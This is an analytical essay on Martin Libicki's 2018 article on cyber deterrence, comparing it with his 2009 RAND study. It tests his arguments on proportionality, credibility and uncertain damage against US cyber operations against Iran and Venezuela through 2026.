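# Martin Libicki's "Expectations of Cyber Deterrence" (2018)

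## What does the article ask, and how does its question differ from that of the 2009 RAND study?

*Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* is an article by Martin C. Libicki, an American scholar of information technology and national security. It appeared in the Winter 2018 issue of *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a journal of the US Air Force's Air University. The article examines the part that the threat of a cyberattack can play in deterrence, the discouraging of hostile acts. A cyberattack disrupts computer systems or corrupts the information in them, whereas cyberespionage is breaking into systems to take information without disrupting them.

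Libicki worked at the National Defense University and on the Navy staff before joining the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit institute that does much of its research for the US armed forces. By 2018 he held a visiting chair in cybersecurity at the US Naval Academy and kept an adjunct post at RAND.

Libicki assumes that other countries already know the United States is good at cyberattack. As long as they do, a cyberattack is a possibility in any serious dispute with Washington, even if no one mentions it. He asks whether the United States should emphasize that possibility by impressing adversaries with what cyberattacks can do, reminding them of its willingness to use them, and spending money to make the attacks more reliable and more painful. He expects this to improve deterrence only modestly, because few hostile acts call for a punishment of the size that a cyberattack delivers, and the damage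 is so hard to predict that an optimistic aggressor can dismiss the threat. He concludes that the United States should probably emphasize the threat of cyberattack only to deter aggression that itself comes through cyberspace.

### Deterrence by punishment

The article deals only with deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging an act by threatening a reprisal against whoever commits it. Libicki sets two conditions for success. The reprisal must hurt the aggressor more than the act benefits it, and the threat must be credible, meaning that the aggressor believes the reprisal will come.

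The conditions conflict. A harsher reprisal satisfies the first more easily, but a government that punishes a small offense with a large attack invites a large attack in return, and the aggressor knows this. Libicki acknowledges that nuclear strategists worked through this problem decades ago, but he claims that cyberattacks raise difficulties here that other weapons raise much less.

The ability to carry out cyberattacks can help the United States deter other countries even if no president explicitly threatens to take down a country's power grid in response to a particular act. A foreign government may be more cautious because it expects to anger the United States and thinks a cyberattack is one possible response. But Libicki concedes in a note that nobody can tell whether deterrence worked in a given case without knowing whether the act would have happened anyway.

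Libicki leaves out several topics. He does not cover deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it harder or less rewarding, though he calls it a valid consideration.

He also leaves out cyberattacks that support kinetic operations, which use physical force. Suppose that an aggressor fears a US air raid, builds air defenses and feels safe again. If its own cyber specialists then warn that the United States could disable those defenses with a cyberattack, it will fear the air raid again, and the cyber capability will have added to deterrence. But this effect is indirect, and Libicki doubts that leaders give such reasoning much weight. He also deals only briefly with cyberattacks on a foreign military by themselves, which would worry a government only if it was at war or expected to be before the effects wore off. This leaves cyberattacks used as punishment in their own right.

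### The study of 2009

Libicki's earlier study, *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), had a narrower audience, the Air Force, which was setting up a new command to fight in cyberspace and had commissioned RAND to study what such fighting could achieve. General James Cartwright, then head of US Strategic Command, had told Congress in 2007 that deterrence required the nation to be able to "take the fight to our adversaries" in cyberspace, as on land, at sea and in the air.

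To test that idea, Libicki defined cyberdeterrence as deterrence in kind, the threat to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack. The RAND study ranks four possible responses from least to most belligerent: diplomatic and economic measures, cyberattack, physical force, and nuclear force. He confined himself to cyberattack because the case for building such a capability assumes that more violent responses will sometimes be ruled out. His definition also excluded cyber responses to other types of attack, a subject he said he would only touch on.

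Deterrence in kind works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear threat has to be frightening enough that nobody ever tests it, because the war that follows a failure may leave little to deter. Police deter criminals again and again, but from a position of authority, and they seldom fear that criminals will punish them back. Like the police, a state that answers cyberattacks in kind must expect to do so repeatedly, because no plausible reprisal in cyberspace would destroy or disarm the offender, but like a nuclear power, it faces an equal that can strike back.

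At the center of the RAND study stand nine questions that seldom trouble nuclear strategists. Libicki called three of them critical and six ancillary.

The most important question is who carried out the attack. Attribution, as specialists call it, was fairly simple when the United States had a single nuclear-armed opponent. Cyberattacks are harder to trace because a hacker can work from a cybercafé or through a stranger's hijacked computer. Libicki's main example was Estonia, where traffic from thousands of hijacked machines flooded government and bank websites in 2007, after the country moved a Russian war memorial. Many people blamed the Russian state. By the time he wrote, a court had convicted one Estonian of Russian descent, and nobody had produced solid evidence against Moscow. Retaliating against the wrong country creates a second enemy. Even when the target is correct, retaliation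 may still fail if the attacker thinks its accuser was guessing, because it then has no reason to believe that behaving better would spare it.

The other two critical questions are whether the victim can put anything of the attacker's at risk, and whether it can do so more than once. Planners could foresee what a nuclear warhead would do to its target, and the thousandth bomb could be as powerful as the first. The damage from a cyberattack depends on flaws in the target's systems and on how quickly its staff repair them. A government could announce a reprisal and carry it out without anyone noticing. A successful attack also shows the target which flaw to fix, which makes the next attack harder.

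One ancillary question is whether a reprisal that fails to deter can at least disarm the attacker. Nuclear strikes could destroy an enemy's missiles, but a hacker needs only a cheap computer and a network connection. Independent hackers can also join a cyber exchange and keep it going after both governments want to stop, whereas there were no freelance nuclear powers. Finally, private firms are expected to help defend against cyberattacks, as they never were against nuclear warheads. If the government treats cyberattacks as acts of war, a power company can plead that an attack was beyond its control, and it has less reason to pay for its own protection.

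Another problem is the threshold, the level of harm above which a state says it will retaliate. Any use of a nuclear weapon crossed a line that everyone recognized, but cyberattacks vary in size, so a government has to choose a level and then prove that a particular attack exceeded it. A cyber reprisal can also provoke a violent response, while nuclear war had no higher level to escalate to. Finally, the attacker may have little worth hitting in cyberspace, whereas both Cold War powers had their survival at stake. The RAND study recounts, for example, that floods of traffic shocked highly networked Estonia in 2007 but passed almost unnoticed in Kyrgyzstan in 2009.

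Jeffrey Caton, a retired colonel at the Army War College, reviewed *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He admired its nine questions but objected that Libicki made nuclear deterrence and physical war look more clear-cut than they are, which made cyberspace look uniquely ambiguous. The criticism has some force, because Libicki's summary contrasts the ambiguities of cyberspace with the "clarities" of nuclear deterrence, yet in the body of the study he describes a long argument among strategists over whether a rational government would carry out a nuclear reprisal at all.

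### Where the two works meet

Not all nine difficulties arise in every situation. Libicki drew a diagram that sorts them by type of attack and type of reprisal, and the table restates the sorting he described in the RAND study.

| Difficulty | Kinetic reprisal for a cyberattack | Cyber reprisal for a cyberattack | Cyber reprisal for another kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it? (critical) | Yes | Yes | No |
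| Can the victim put assets at risk? (critical) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it do so repeatedly? (critical) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a reprisal disarm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Will third parties join in? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it send the right message at home? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where is the threshold? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can both sides avoid escalation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the attacker have little worth hitting? | No | Mainly here | No |

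The 2009 RAND study was about cyber reprisals for cyberattacks, and all nine difficulties apply to them. The 2018 article is mostly about the case in the last column, which Libicki had largely put aside in 2009. In that case the reprisal is still a cyberattack, but it can be meant to deter any act hostile to US interests.

The two works also make different comparisons. In 2009 Libicki compared cyberdeterrence with nuclear deterrence, and also with plain defense, since a successful threat might save money on security. In 2018 he compares cyberattack with the other punishments open to the United States, including air raids, blockades and embargoes. This partly answers another of Caton's complaints in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that the earlier work separated the military side of cyberspace from diplomatic and economic power.

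Attribution came first among the critical questions in the 2009 study but has almost no role in the 2018 article. The table suggests this is because it is usually obvious who launched an invasion. When Libicki does discuss attribution in the article, he is mostly concerned with whether the United States would admit to its own cyberattacks. He thinks it would if it meant them as reprisals.

Libicki still had doubts about attribution in 2013. In an analysis for the Italian Institute for International Political Studies, Libicki (2013) responded to Defense Department leaders' claim that attribution was now good. He allowed that it might be good when hackers break in repeatedly and carry off large amounts of information, but doubted that the same held for attackers who need to get in only once. That year he also addressed a problem much closer to that of the later article in *Brandishing cyberattack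 capabilities* (Libicki, 2013). He started from the point that deterrence requires others to have a good idea of what reprisals they might face, and that cyberattack capabilities are hard to show off.

The 2018 article makes two arguments. The one about uncertain damage comes directly from the 2009 question about putting assets at risk. The other, about fitting the reprisal to the act, has no row in the table. The closest row, on the threshold, concerns when a cyberattack is bad enough to deserve a response, whereas the 2018 argument concerns whether a cyberattack is a proportionate response to a physical act. Libicki had already noted in the RAND study that retaliation in kind raises fewer issues of proportion than more violent responses do.

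### Did Libicki change his mind about credibility?

The two works seem to contradict each other on credibility. In the RAND study, Libicki called the will to retaliate "much less of an issue" in cyberspace than in nuclear deterrence. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation has to persuade its enemy that it would risk its own destruction. A cyber exchange is expensive and unpleasant, but both sides survive it. The victim will still have to deter later attacks, so it can be rational to strike back for the sake of its reputation. In the 2018 article, Libicki treats credibility as one of the two conditions on which deterrence depends, and he thinks cyber threats will often fail to meet it.

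Much of the contradiction between Libicki's 2009 and 2018 views disappears when we distinguish the acts to be deterred. His 2009 judgment concerned reprisals for cyberattacks, and in 2018 he still holds that the United States can credibly threaten such reprisals, but he finds "credibility for other scenarios" problematic.

Libicki had touched on the article's question in the 2009 RAND study. Near the end of his chapter on the nine questions, he mentioned the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who had written about using nuclear threats to get one's way on non-nuclear matters, such as a conventional attack in Europe. Libicki wrote that a cyber equivalent would need disputes below the level of cyberwar that the threat of cyberwar could settle, and that the uncertainties of cyberwar might make this unworkable. The article develops that brief remark. One of its notes adds that vague nuclear threats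 against non-nuclear behavior seldom worked during the Cold War, largely because the other side did not believe them.

The article differs from the study because of intervening events as well as the change of question. In 2009 Libicki wrote that no one had yet retaliated in cyberspace, and he suggested that a state's record of striking back might matter more than doubts about its will. By 2018 North Korea had attacked Sony and Russia had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee. The United States may have responded covertly, but Libicki observes that it had never openly used a cyberattack in reprisal for anything. That record weakens its threats against both cyberattacks and other acts, so on this point the article is more pessimistic than the study even where they address the same subject.

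Libicki does not present the article as a revision of the 2009 study, which he cites only once, in note 11, to support a remark that any policy of deterrence in cyberspace faces many difficulties. The remark comes immediately after his claim that a cyberattack is the only form of aggression for which fitting the reprisal to the act is not a major problem. He recommends reserving the cyber threat for aggression through cyberspace, the one use to which all nine difficulties from the 2009 study apply, including attribution. In 2009 he thought these difficulties serious enough to advise that the United States might first exhaust diplomatic, economic and legal responses. He discussed deterring cyberattacks again before Congress in *It Takes More than Offensive Capability to Have an Effective Cyberdeterrence Posture* (2017), but the article cites only the 2009 study on the difficulties of the use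 he recommends.

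## Which hostile acts can the threat of a cyberattack deter?

Libicki bases his argument about matching reprisals to acts on what he calls a deterrence scale. Every hostile act has a range of reprisals that are harsh enough to deter it and mild enough for the aggressor to believe the threat. Conversely, any given reprisal can deter only a certain range of acts.

The smallest reprisal in the range harms the aggressor as much as the act benefits it. The largest depends on how hard the aggressor can hit back, so the aggressor has good reason to make its counter-threat look as painful and credible as it can. Once it believes that Washington has taken the counter-threat seriously, it can dismiss the threat of a very large reprisal, because it doubts Washington would enter a large exchange over a small offense. Washington might still accept a small exchange to stay credible to other countries it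 wants to deter. Libicki adds in a note that fear of cyber reprisals helped stall the American response to Russian operations during the 2016 election.

An example with invented numbers, not Libicki's, shows how the two limits work. Suppose an act is worth 10 to the aggressor, who does not believe the United States would carry out a reprisal that inflicts a loss of more than 20. A reprisal that inflicts a loss of 5 does not deter the act, because the aggressor still gains 5. A loss of 40 would be ruinous, but the aggressor does not expect it. Only reprisals that inflict a loss between 10 and 20 deter the act. Now suppose the reprisal always inflicts a loss of 15, and the aggressor believes only in reprisals up to twice the value of the act. The reprisal then deters acts worth between 7.5 and 15, because the aggressor would still gain from a more valuable act and would not believe in so harsh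 a reprisal for a less valuable one.

All this depends on the aggressor reading American intentions correctly, which Libicki admits may be too much to expect. Leaders tend to assume that their rivals think as they do. When a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988, Iran's leaders thought the United States was about to intervene on Iraq's side. Libicki considers this belief one of the important reasons they settled their war with Iraq. Such leaders might believe the United States would carry out a reprisal that Washington would consider excessive. But they have less reason to believe this each time the United States holds back where they would have struck.

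### Why the range is narrow for cyberattack

The threat of a cyberattack adds little to the most severe threats the United States can already make. The added prospect of computer failures will hardly sway an aggressor that expects nuclear strikes, occupation or a thorough air campaign. Libicki thinks a cyberattack would have looked minor beside NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, though it might have stood out beside a cruise missile strike like the one on Sudan in 1998. Since cyberattacks mostly cause economic losses rather than deaths, their damage is closer to that of a blockade or an embargo. But a serious embargo would dominate the aggressor's thinking by itself, and a country already under one may believe it is too cut off from the United States for American hackers to reach. That belief would weaken deterrence even if it were wrong.

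Libicki writes that the United States has renounced the mildest cyberattacks, such as defacing websites or flooding them with traffic, though he cites no source. He shows that other governments are less restrained. China, for example, condoned hackers who defaced the website of Lotte, a South Korean company, after South Korea accepted a missile defense system.

That leaves cyberattacks that would hurt badly but fall short of an air campaign. Many of the obvious targets are critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Libicki writes that the United States signed on to a UN "convention" that renounces cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which could limit what it can threaten short of armed conflict. During armed conflict the promise would matter less, but the additional pain of a cyberattack would matter less too.

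### What the UN norm allows

The document behind this claim is the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), in which experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, recommended "voluntary, non-binding" norms to governments. The report is not a convention, because a convention is a treaty that binds the states that join it.

Paragraph 13(f) is also narrower than Libicki's paraphrase. The experts asked states not to conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their "obligations under international law" and either deliberately damages critical infrastructure or disrupts the services it provides to the public. Taken literally, this covers only what international law already forbids. In paragraph 10 the experts confirmed that norms do not seek to prohibit otherwise lawful action, and elsewhere they noted states' right to take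 measures consistent with international law. The summary at the front of the report omits the qualification about international law, so anyone who relied on it would understand the norm roughly as Libicki paraphrases it.

The norm therefore allows lawful reprisals, though the law permits few. A state may defend itself against an armed attack. Against lesser wrongs, it may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. These must not involve force, must be proportionate and must aim to make the offender stop. A government that blacked out a city purely as punishment would struggle to justify it as either self-defense or a countermeasure.

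Breaking the norm would also embarrass the United States, which had promoted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* described the norm's adoption as an American success, but doubted that it clarified much, because each state classifies critical infrastructure differently. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), by a later group of experts, left that classification to each state and gave examples ranging from energy, water and finance to education and elections. That list is so broad that few targets worth attacking fall outside it. Libicki is wrong about the norm's legal force, but he has a point that ignoring it would be politically damaging.

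Libicki also recognizes that other governments may not trust the promise. A government that professes such norms but does not follow them may expect the United States to do the same, by breaking the norm outright, declaring that some cyberattack amounts to war, or acting covertly. He concedes that the threat of a cyberattack may then be credible even where the threat of physical force is not.

### Matching physical and virtual harm

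A reprisal should be related to the offense, and a government that answers a physical attack with a cyberattack has to explain why the two are comparable. Libicki thinks this is hard to explain in advance, because people have likened cyberattacks to nuclear attacks while also observing that cyberattacks "have yet to kill anyone".

That observation now needs a qualification. In June 2024 criminals used ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, to attack Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that several factors had contributed, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The attack was the work of criminals, though, and no government had set out to kill anyone.

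Other cyberattacks have done visible physical damage. In *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, Matthews (2026) reports that an attack on hundreds of French supermarkets caused fires and destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros. French authorities blamed Iran. Such damage is easier than a frozen website to compare with the damage from a bomb.

Even so, comparing a cyberattack with the act it punishes can seem strained. In March 2026 Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, said it had attacked the American medical equipment company Stryker in retaliation for a US missile strike on an Iranian school. Gizmodo reported that the strike had killed at least 175 people and that the hackers had remotely wiped the company's devices. Few people would regard the two harms as equal, even though Handala publicly linked them.

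### Hitting leaders and replacing harsher threats

Cyberattacks can hurt a country's leaders while largely sparing its people, which Libicki thinks could make the threat of a painful reprisal more credible. Without widespread suffering, other countries are less likely to call the reprisal disproportionate, and the leaders may lack the evidence to justify hitting back. He compares this with economic sanctions, where the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that measures aimed at leaders are no more effective than general ones but are politically easier to keep up. Targeting leaders can be difficult, though, since emptying a dictator's foreign bank account, for instance, may harm the bank more than the dictator.

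Libicki also argues that adding a cyber option can weaken deterrence, contrary to the common assumption that a government with more options must deter better. The option helps if the United States previously had no usable response to some act. But an aggressor may also conclude that it will now face a cyberattack instead of something worse. The more insistently Washington threatens to use its cyber capabilities, the more it may suggest that it is ruling out riskier and costlier responses.

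The earlier example can also illustrate this if the aggressor's belief is treated as a probability. Suppose that the aggressor sees a two-in-three chance of an air raid that would inflict a loss of 18. Its expected loss is 12, which is more than the 10 it hopes to gain, so it holds back. The United States then advertises a cyberattack that would inflict a loss of 8, and the aggressor becomes certain that it will face this instead of the air raid. The threat is now more credible, but it no longer deters the aggressor because the expected loss of 8 is less than the hoped-for gain of 10.

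### American reprisals before and after 2018

Libicki's claim that the United States had never openly used a cyberattack in reprisal does not rule out secret ones. Many people believe that it helped create Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, and that it interfered with North Korean missile tests. It took credit for neither, and Libicki reasons that it might have claimed them if it had wanted them to deter anyone. He also suggests that it hesitates because it sees itself as setting a standard that other countries use to justify their own conduct, though he allows that there may be no precedent left to set if others have already crossed the line.

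The clearest later case began on June 20, 2019, when Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. DW reported that President Trump called off an air strike because he had learned that it would kill 150 people, which he said was not "proportionate". The United States carried out a cyberattack the same day. Nakishima and Sonne (2019), in *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran*, called it retaliatory and reported that it knocked out a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to target oil tankers.

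The White House judged the cyberattack proportional to the loss of the drone, according to an August 2019 account in Arkansas Online. This is almost exactly how the deterrence scale is supposed to work, with an air strike above the range and a cyberattack inside it. The case also shows that an American government can find a cyber response that matches a physical act, which Libicki thought difficult. But this match was unusually easy because Iran had destroyed an uncrewed drone and lost data in return.

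It is much less clear that the operation deterred Iran. Officials told the newspaper that tankers had suffered no significant covert attacks in the two months since, although Iran had seized a British tanker in retaliation for the detention of one of its own ships. But losing the database would have made covert attacks harder even if Iran did not fear another reprisal. Some officials privately doubted that the operation was worth the resulting loss of access to intelligence, and current and former officials said that a cyberattack does not necessarily deter as a military strike would.

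The operation was not overt either. Nakishima and Sonne quoted a Pentagon spokeswoman who declined, as a matter of policy, to discuss it, and the details came from anonymous officials whose accounts conflicted. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019) said that the attack had disabled computers controlling rocket and missile launchers, but a senior defense official quoted by Arkansas Online denied that missile systems were targets. Other governments that the United States might have wanted to impress could not be sure what it had done.

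The U.S. cyberattack on Iran in June 2019 also resembles the substitution Libicki feared, but there is little basis for saying that it displaced a harsher response. Iran had faced the prospect of an air strike and was hit with a cyberattack instead. GZERO Media's *Trump Throws a Cyber Jab at Iran* describes the cyberattack as a message that stopped short of war. However, Trump said he called off the air strike because of the expected deaths.

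On September 14, 2019, drones attacked Saudi oil facilities. Washington and Riyadh blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Two officials later told Reuters that the United States had responded with a secret cyber operation against Iran's ability to spread propaganda (*U.S. carried out secret cyber strike on Iran*, 2019). The Pentagon also publicly sent thousands of troops and equipment to Saudi Arabia, Reuters noted. Iran's communications minister said the Americans "must have dreamt it" (The Washington Times, 2019). A reprisal that the target can dismiss so easily does little to deter others.

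The United States used both cyber and physical force in early 2024, after a drone attack by Iran-backed militias killed three American service members in Jordan. The Times of Israel reported that the response included a cyberattack on an Iranian military ship, meant to stop it from passing intelligence to the Houthis, the Iran-aligned militants who were attacking merchant shipping from Yemen. The cyberattack's purpose was therefore at least partly practical. VOA's *US Cyberattack Hit 2 Iranian Military Ships in Red Sea* reports that the cyberattack also targeted a frigate, and lists air strikes on seven locations in Syria and Iraq. The cyberattack was a minor part of the punishment compared with those strikes, as Libicki's argument would predict.

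### Cyberattacks in support of military strikes

Libicki's argument leaves aside the use of cyber operations to support military strikes, which is the use American officials have since acknowledged most openly. The Record reported that US Cyber Command disrupted Iranian missile defenses in 2025 to help American forces bomb nuclear sites. It described remarks in March 2026 by General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as the most public acknowledgment to date of the command's role in major operations.

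In the most striking of these cases, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on January 3, 2026. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "a certain expertise" had largely turned off the lights of Caracas. Officials told the New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air defense radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. However, Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* cites photographs and videos of serious physical damage at at least three substations, so hackers may have caused only part of the blackout.

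The raid strengthens Libicki's point about distrust. If the officials' account is right, the United States used a cyberattack against a power grid despite supporting the UN norm, and other governments have less reason to think the norm would restrain the United States in future. However, the raid was not a reprisal and does not show that the threat of a blackout deters anyone.

The Pentagon does not seem reluctant to use such capabilities either. Its cyber chief, Katie Sutton, said in September 2026 that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what its forces could supply (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). But Washington still punishes some hostile acts in more traditional ways. In August 2026 it sanctioned Iranian hackers tied to breaches of critical infrastructure, and four of the five people named also faced criminal charges (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers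 tied to critical-infrastructure breaches*).

Britain has gone further in publicly tying its cyber operations to deterrence. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands its cyber and special operations forces, confirmed that Britain was conducting offensive cyber operations. He said that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea needed to understand that they would face consequences for their own. Jason Healey, a former White House director of cyber policy, told Matthews that governments might be speaking more openly to intimidate these countries, but that "it’s been long clear that doesn’t work".

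## Why does uncertainty about the damage weaken the threat?

A reprisal that would do the right amount of damage on average can still fail to deter if nobody can predict its effects. Libicki acknowledges that all warfare is uncertain, but a government that fears an air raid has a good idea of what a bomb does, how exposed its assets are and what its air defenses can stop. It can also estimate the cost of recovery, which is mostly the cost of replacing what the bombs destroy. Libicki gives four reasons why the damage from a cyberattack is harder to predict.

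The target does not know what tools the attacker has, although Stuxnet and the documents Edward Snowden leaked suggest that the American arsenal is impressive. An attacker with impressive tools may still be unable to hurt a particular target. A missile threatens everything within range, but a tool that breaks into one country's banks may be useless against another's. Even the attacker cannot be sure what it can reach until its specialists are inside the target's systems, and defenders may not know how vulnerable they are until someone tests them. The attacker also sees only part of the target's defenses, and both sides may be unsure how long the target will take to recover.

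Libicki uses recovery time as a first approximation of the pain a cyberattack causes. Most cyberattacks leave equipment intact, so losses mount while the system is out of use. Recovery lasts until staff have restored service or, if the attack corrupted data, until they have found and removed the errors. By this measure, a week without a payment system hurts about seven times as much as a day without one. But losses don't always grow steadily. A refrigerated warehouse may lose little in the first hour and all its stock by the second day. An attack that wrecks machinery, as Stuxnet did, also adds the cost of replacing it.

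Even a perfect forecast of the outage would not show how much it would trouble a country's leaders. Libicki assumes that leaders care most about their regime's legitimacy and survival, and it is hard to foresee how a week without banking would affect either.

### The optimistic aggressor

When people face a threat of unknown size, pessimists exaggerate it and optimists play it down. These errors might cancel out if deterrence had to work on everyone, but it has to work only on leaders tempted to do something that would provoke a reprisal. Libicki argues that anyone inclined to take on the United States must be optimistic about the outcome. He concludes that of two threats with the same expected size, the more predictable one should deter more, even if the other could turn out worse. An optimist can believe that a cyberattack will fail or do little damage, but has less reason to believe this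 about an air raid.

In the invented example of the deterrence scale, only a reprisal that inflicts a loss between 10 and 20 deters an act worth 10. Suppose a missile strike is certain to inflict a loss of 15, while a cyberattack is equally likely to inflict 0 or 30. Both average 15, but neither possible result of the cyberattack lies between 10 and 20. An optimistic aggressor who sees an 80 percent chance that the cyberattack will do no damage expects to lose only 6, and goes ahead with the act. The cyberattack deters only an aggressor who thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of working, because a third of 30 is 10.

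Libicki's inference that bold leaders will also be optimistic about how much damage a cyberattack would do is questionable. A leader who is confident of seizing a border province may still fear a banking collapse. Libicki mentions Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, whose leaders could be pessimistic about their countries' future if they did not act. Such leaders are hard to deter with any weapon, because they expect to lose by holding back.

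The United States would have doubts too. If the cyberattack in the example failed, the threat would look empty, and if it worked, the reprisal would be excessive. A president who thought both results too likely might reject the option. Deterrence depends only on what the aggressor believes, so American doubts affect it indirectly. An aggressor who knows how American leaders think may conclude that they will never use a weapon with such uncertain effects, whatever they say.

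### Explaining the threat away

Leaders planning aggression may first need to win over their political and military elites, and uncertainty about the damage makes it easier to dismiss a cyber threat in front of them. Libicki's extreme example is Mao Zedong, who called American nuclear weapons a "paper tiger" because hundreds of millions of people in a vast agricultural country would survive a nuclear war. The remark's political purpose was to keep the Chinese from being intimidated, though critics derided it as mad. China had, after all, fought the United States in Korea without suffering air raids on its own territory.

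A government facing a cyber threat could call it empty, as Iran's communications minister did with the reported cyberattack of 2019. It could also say that only the careless would suffer, or condemn the United States for militarizing cyberspace. But calling the threat empty can backfire when Washington has made no explicit threat. People who have never imagined losing access to their money may start to worry when their government assures them it cannot happen.

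The United States could publicize how painful its cyberattacks are, but doing so might frighten its own citizens, who could then oppose a confrontation for fear that their systems would fail. Libicki thinks such a campaign makes more sense if it can focus on a single adversary and if Americans feel safe from retaliation, whether or not they are.

### Why cyberattacks are hard to demonstrate

The most convincing evidence would be a successful attack on a real foreign target, but the purpose of deterrence is to make such attacks unnecessary. Libicki had examined this problem in his 2013 RAND report, *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*. An attack works only against particular software, set up and managed in a particular way, so success against one system is weak evidence that an attack on another would succeed. If the method is revealed, the target also learns which flaws to repair. No cyberattack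 had caused destruction or casualties comparable to those of conventional war, so governments had no past example to point to.

According to the report, Harris (2013) says brandishing was supposed to declare that the capability exists, suggest that the owner might use it in particular circumstances, and indicate that it would really hurt. The most obvious method was to break into an enemy's system and leave a "calling card" in the hope that word would reach national leaders. Repeated break-ins through new flaws might convince them that the intruder could return at will.

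Breaking into a system is much easier than making it fail. To disrupt it, the attacker must know what would make it fail and must prevent its administrators from quickly finding and repairing the damage. A calling card therefore proves access but leaves the potential damage uncertain. Libicki saw that it might still intimidate a target that could not tell access from the ability to disrupt. Other targets might believe they could disconnect their systems in wartime, or that nobody could get in at all. The report called brandishing "no panacea" and warned that it would probably not rescue a deterrence policy that was otherwise weak.

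According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, one of these drawbacks can be an advantage. Because cyber weapons can be expensive to develop, a government that deliberately gives one up shows that it is serious, and its choice of weapon shows how much it cares about the dispute. Giving up a weapon might demonstrate resolve, but it would not show the target how much damage the remaining weapons could do.

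Showing that an attack is possible also does not prove that a government would carry it out. After the New York Times described an American effort to signal that the United States could attack Russia's power grid, a commentator in War on the Rocks, an online national security publication, had little doubt about the capability. The commentator was less sure what Russian act would lead Washington to cut off power in a nuclear-armed country, which might mistake the blackout for the first step of a larger attack.

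### The cost of defense as a ceiling

The target can also reduce the damage in advance. Libicki argues that in the long run a cyber threat can be no greater than the labor, time, money and inconvenience needed to bring the risk down to a tolerable level. If the aggressor in the example could spend 4 on security and make the cyberattack almost harmless, it would still gain about 6 from its act, however much damage the attack would have done to unprotected systems. Libicki suggests that a country that does not pay for protection may not fear the threat much. He does not think anyone could be so confident about a nuclear threat.

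In note 16, Libicki qualifies the argument, which treats a country as a single actor that can move money wherever it likes. Leaders might pay $2 to avoid the blame for an attack on a private network whose owners would not or could not spend $1 to protect it, and there may be no reliable way to turn the leaders' $2 into better security. The threat can then exceed the cost of defense. Poor security is also weaker evidence that leaders are unafraid, because they may be frightened but unable to make private companies act. And since the cost of defense limits the threat only in the long run, that limit does little to help a government that discovers its weakness during a crisis.

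In another note, Libicki summarizes a related argument by the political scientists Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke. They think cyber threats generally have limited power to coerce because a target that finds one unbearable can disconnect the threatened networks from the outside. Libicki replies that disconnecting does more harm every year as countries become more digital. If he is right, the limit on how much cyber threats can coerce is rising.

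### Can an unknown danger frighten more than a known one?

Uncertainty can also make a threat more frightening. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for this early in the nuclear standoff, describing a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that raise the risk of an accidental one, and its opponent may back down without believing that anyone would choose war. In the example's terms, nobody would believe a threat to deliberately inflict a loss of 100. But a 15 percent chance of accidentally suffering that loss is an expected loss of 15, enough to deter an act worth 10. Malicious software that might spread far beyond its target could pose a similar risk.

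Schelling's argument does not carry over completely to cyberattacks, however. He was concerned with doubt about whether a disaster would happen, and few people doubted that a nuclear war would be terrible. With a cyberattack, the size of the disaster is also in doubt, which gives an optimist another reason not to worry.

The strength of the threat also depends on attitudes to risk. Someone who dislikes risk will find an even chance of losing 0 or 30 worse than a certain loss of 15, so the cyberattack will deter them more than the missile strike. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who face losses often prefer a gamble to a certain loss of the same average size. That supports Libicki's view, although they studied individuals choosing between sums of money rather than governments choosing whether to attack.

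Libicki's work contains two examples of uncertainty inhibiting a government. In the 2013 report he suggested that the United States could discourage rivals from relying on networked weapons by making them doubt their own systems and data. It would not have to claim responsibility, because the aim was to expose the rival's weakness rather than to advertise American strength. His account of the 2016 election is closer to deterrence, since fear of cyber reprisals helped hold back the United States. But Washington was then deciding how to respond to Russia, so the case shows that an uncertain threat can restrain a cautious government but is weaker evidence about one already inclined to attack.

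To decide between the two views, researchers would need to know how leaders considering aggression weighed cyber threats against more predictable ones. Records of their deliberations would help most. An experiment could also hold the average damage constant and vary only its predictability. In *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, Soesanto (2022) complains that the field lacks large data sets, thorough case studies and detailed technical knowledge of operations, and he criticizes escalation studies that use participants with no operational experience. Despite these gaps, he counted 759 works that discussed cyber deterrence in 2018 alone, though the number had fallen to 368 by 2021.

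### Evidence from attempts at coercion

Some research on cyber coercion, such as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, focuses on compellence (forcing an opponent to do something) rather than deterrence. Libicki notes that deterrence is generally considered easier, so a cyberattack that fails to compel does not prove that the threat of one cannot deter.

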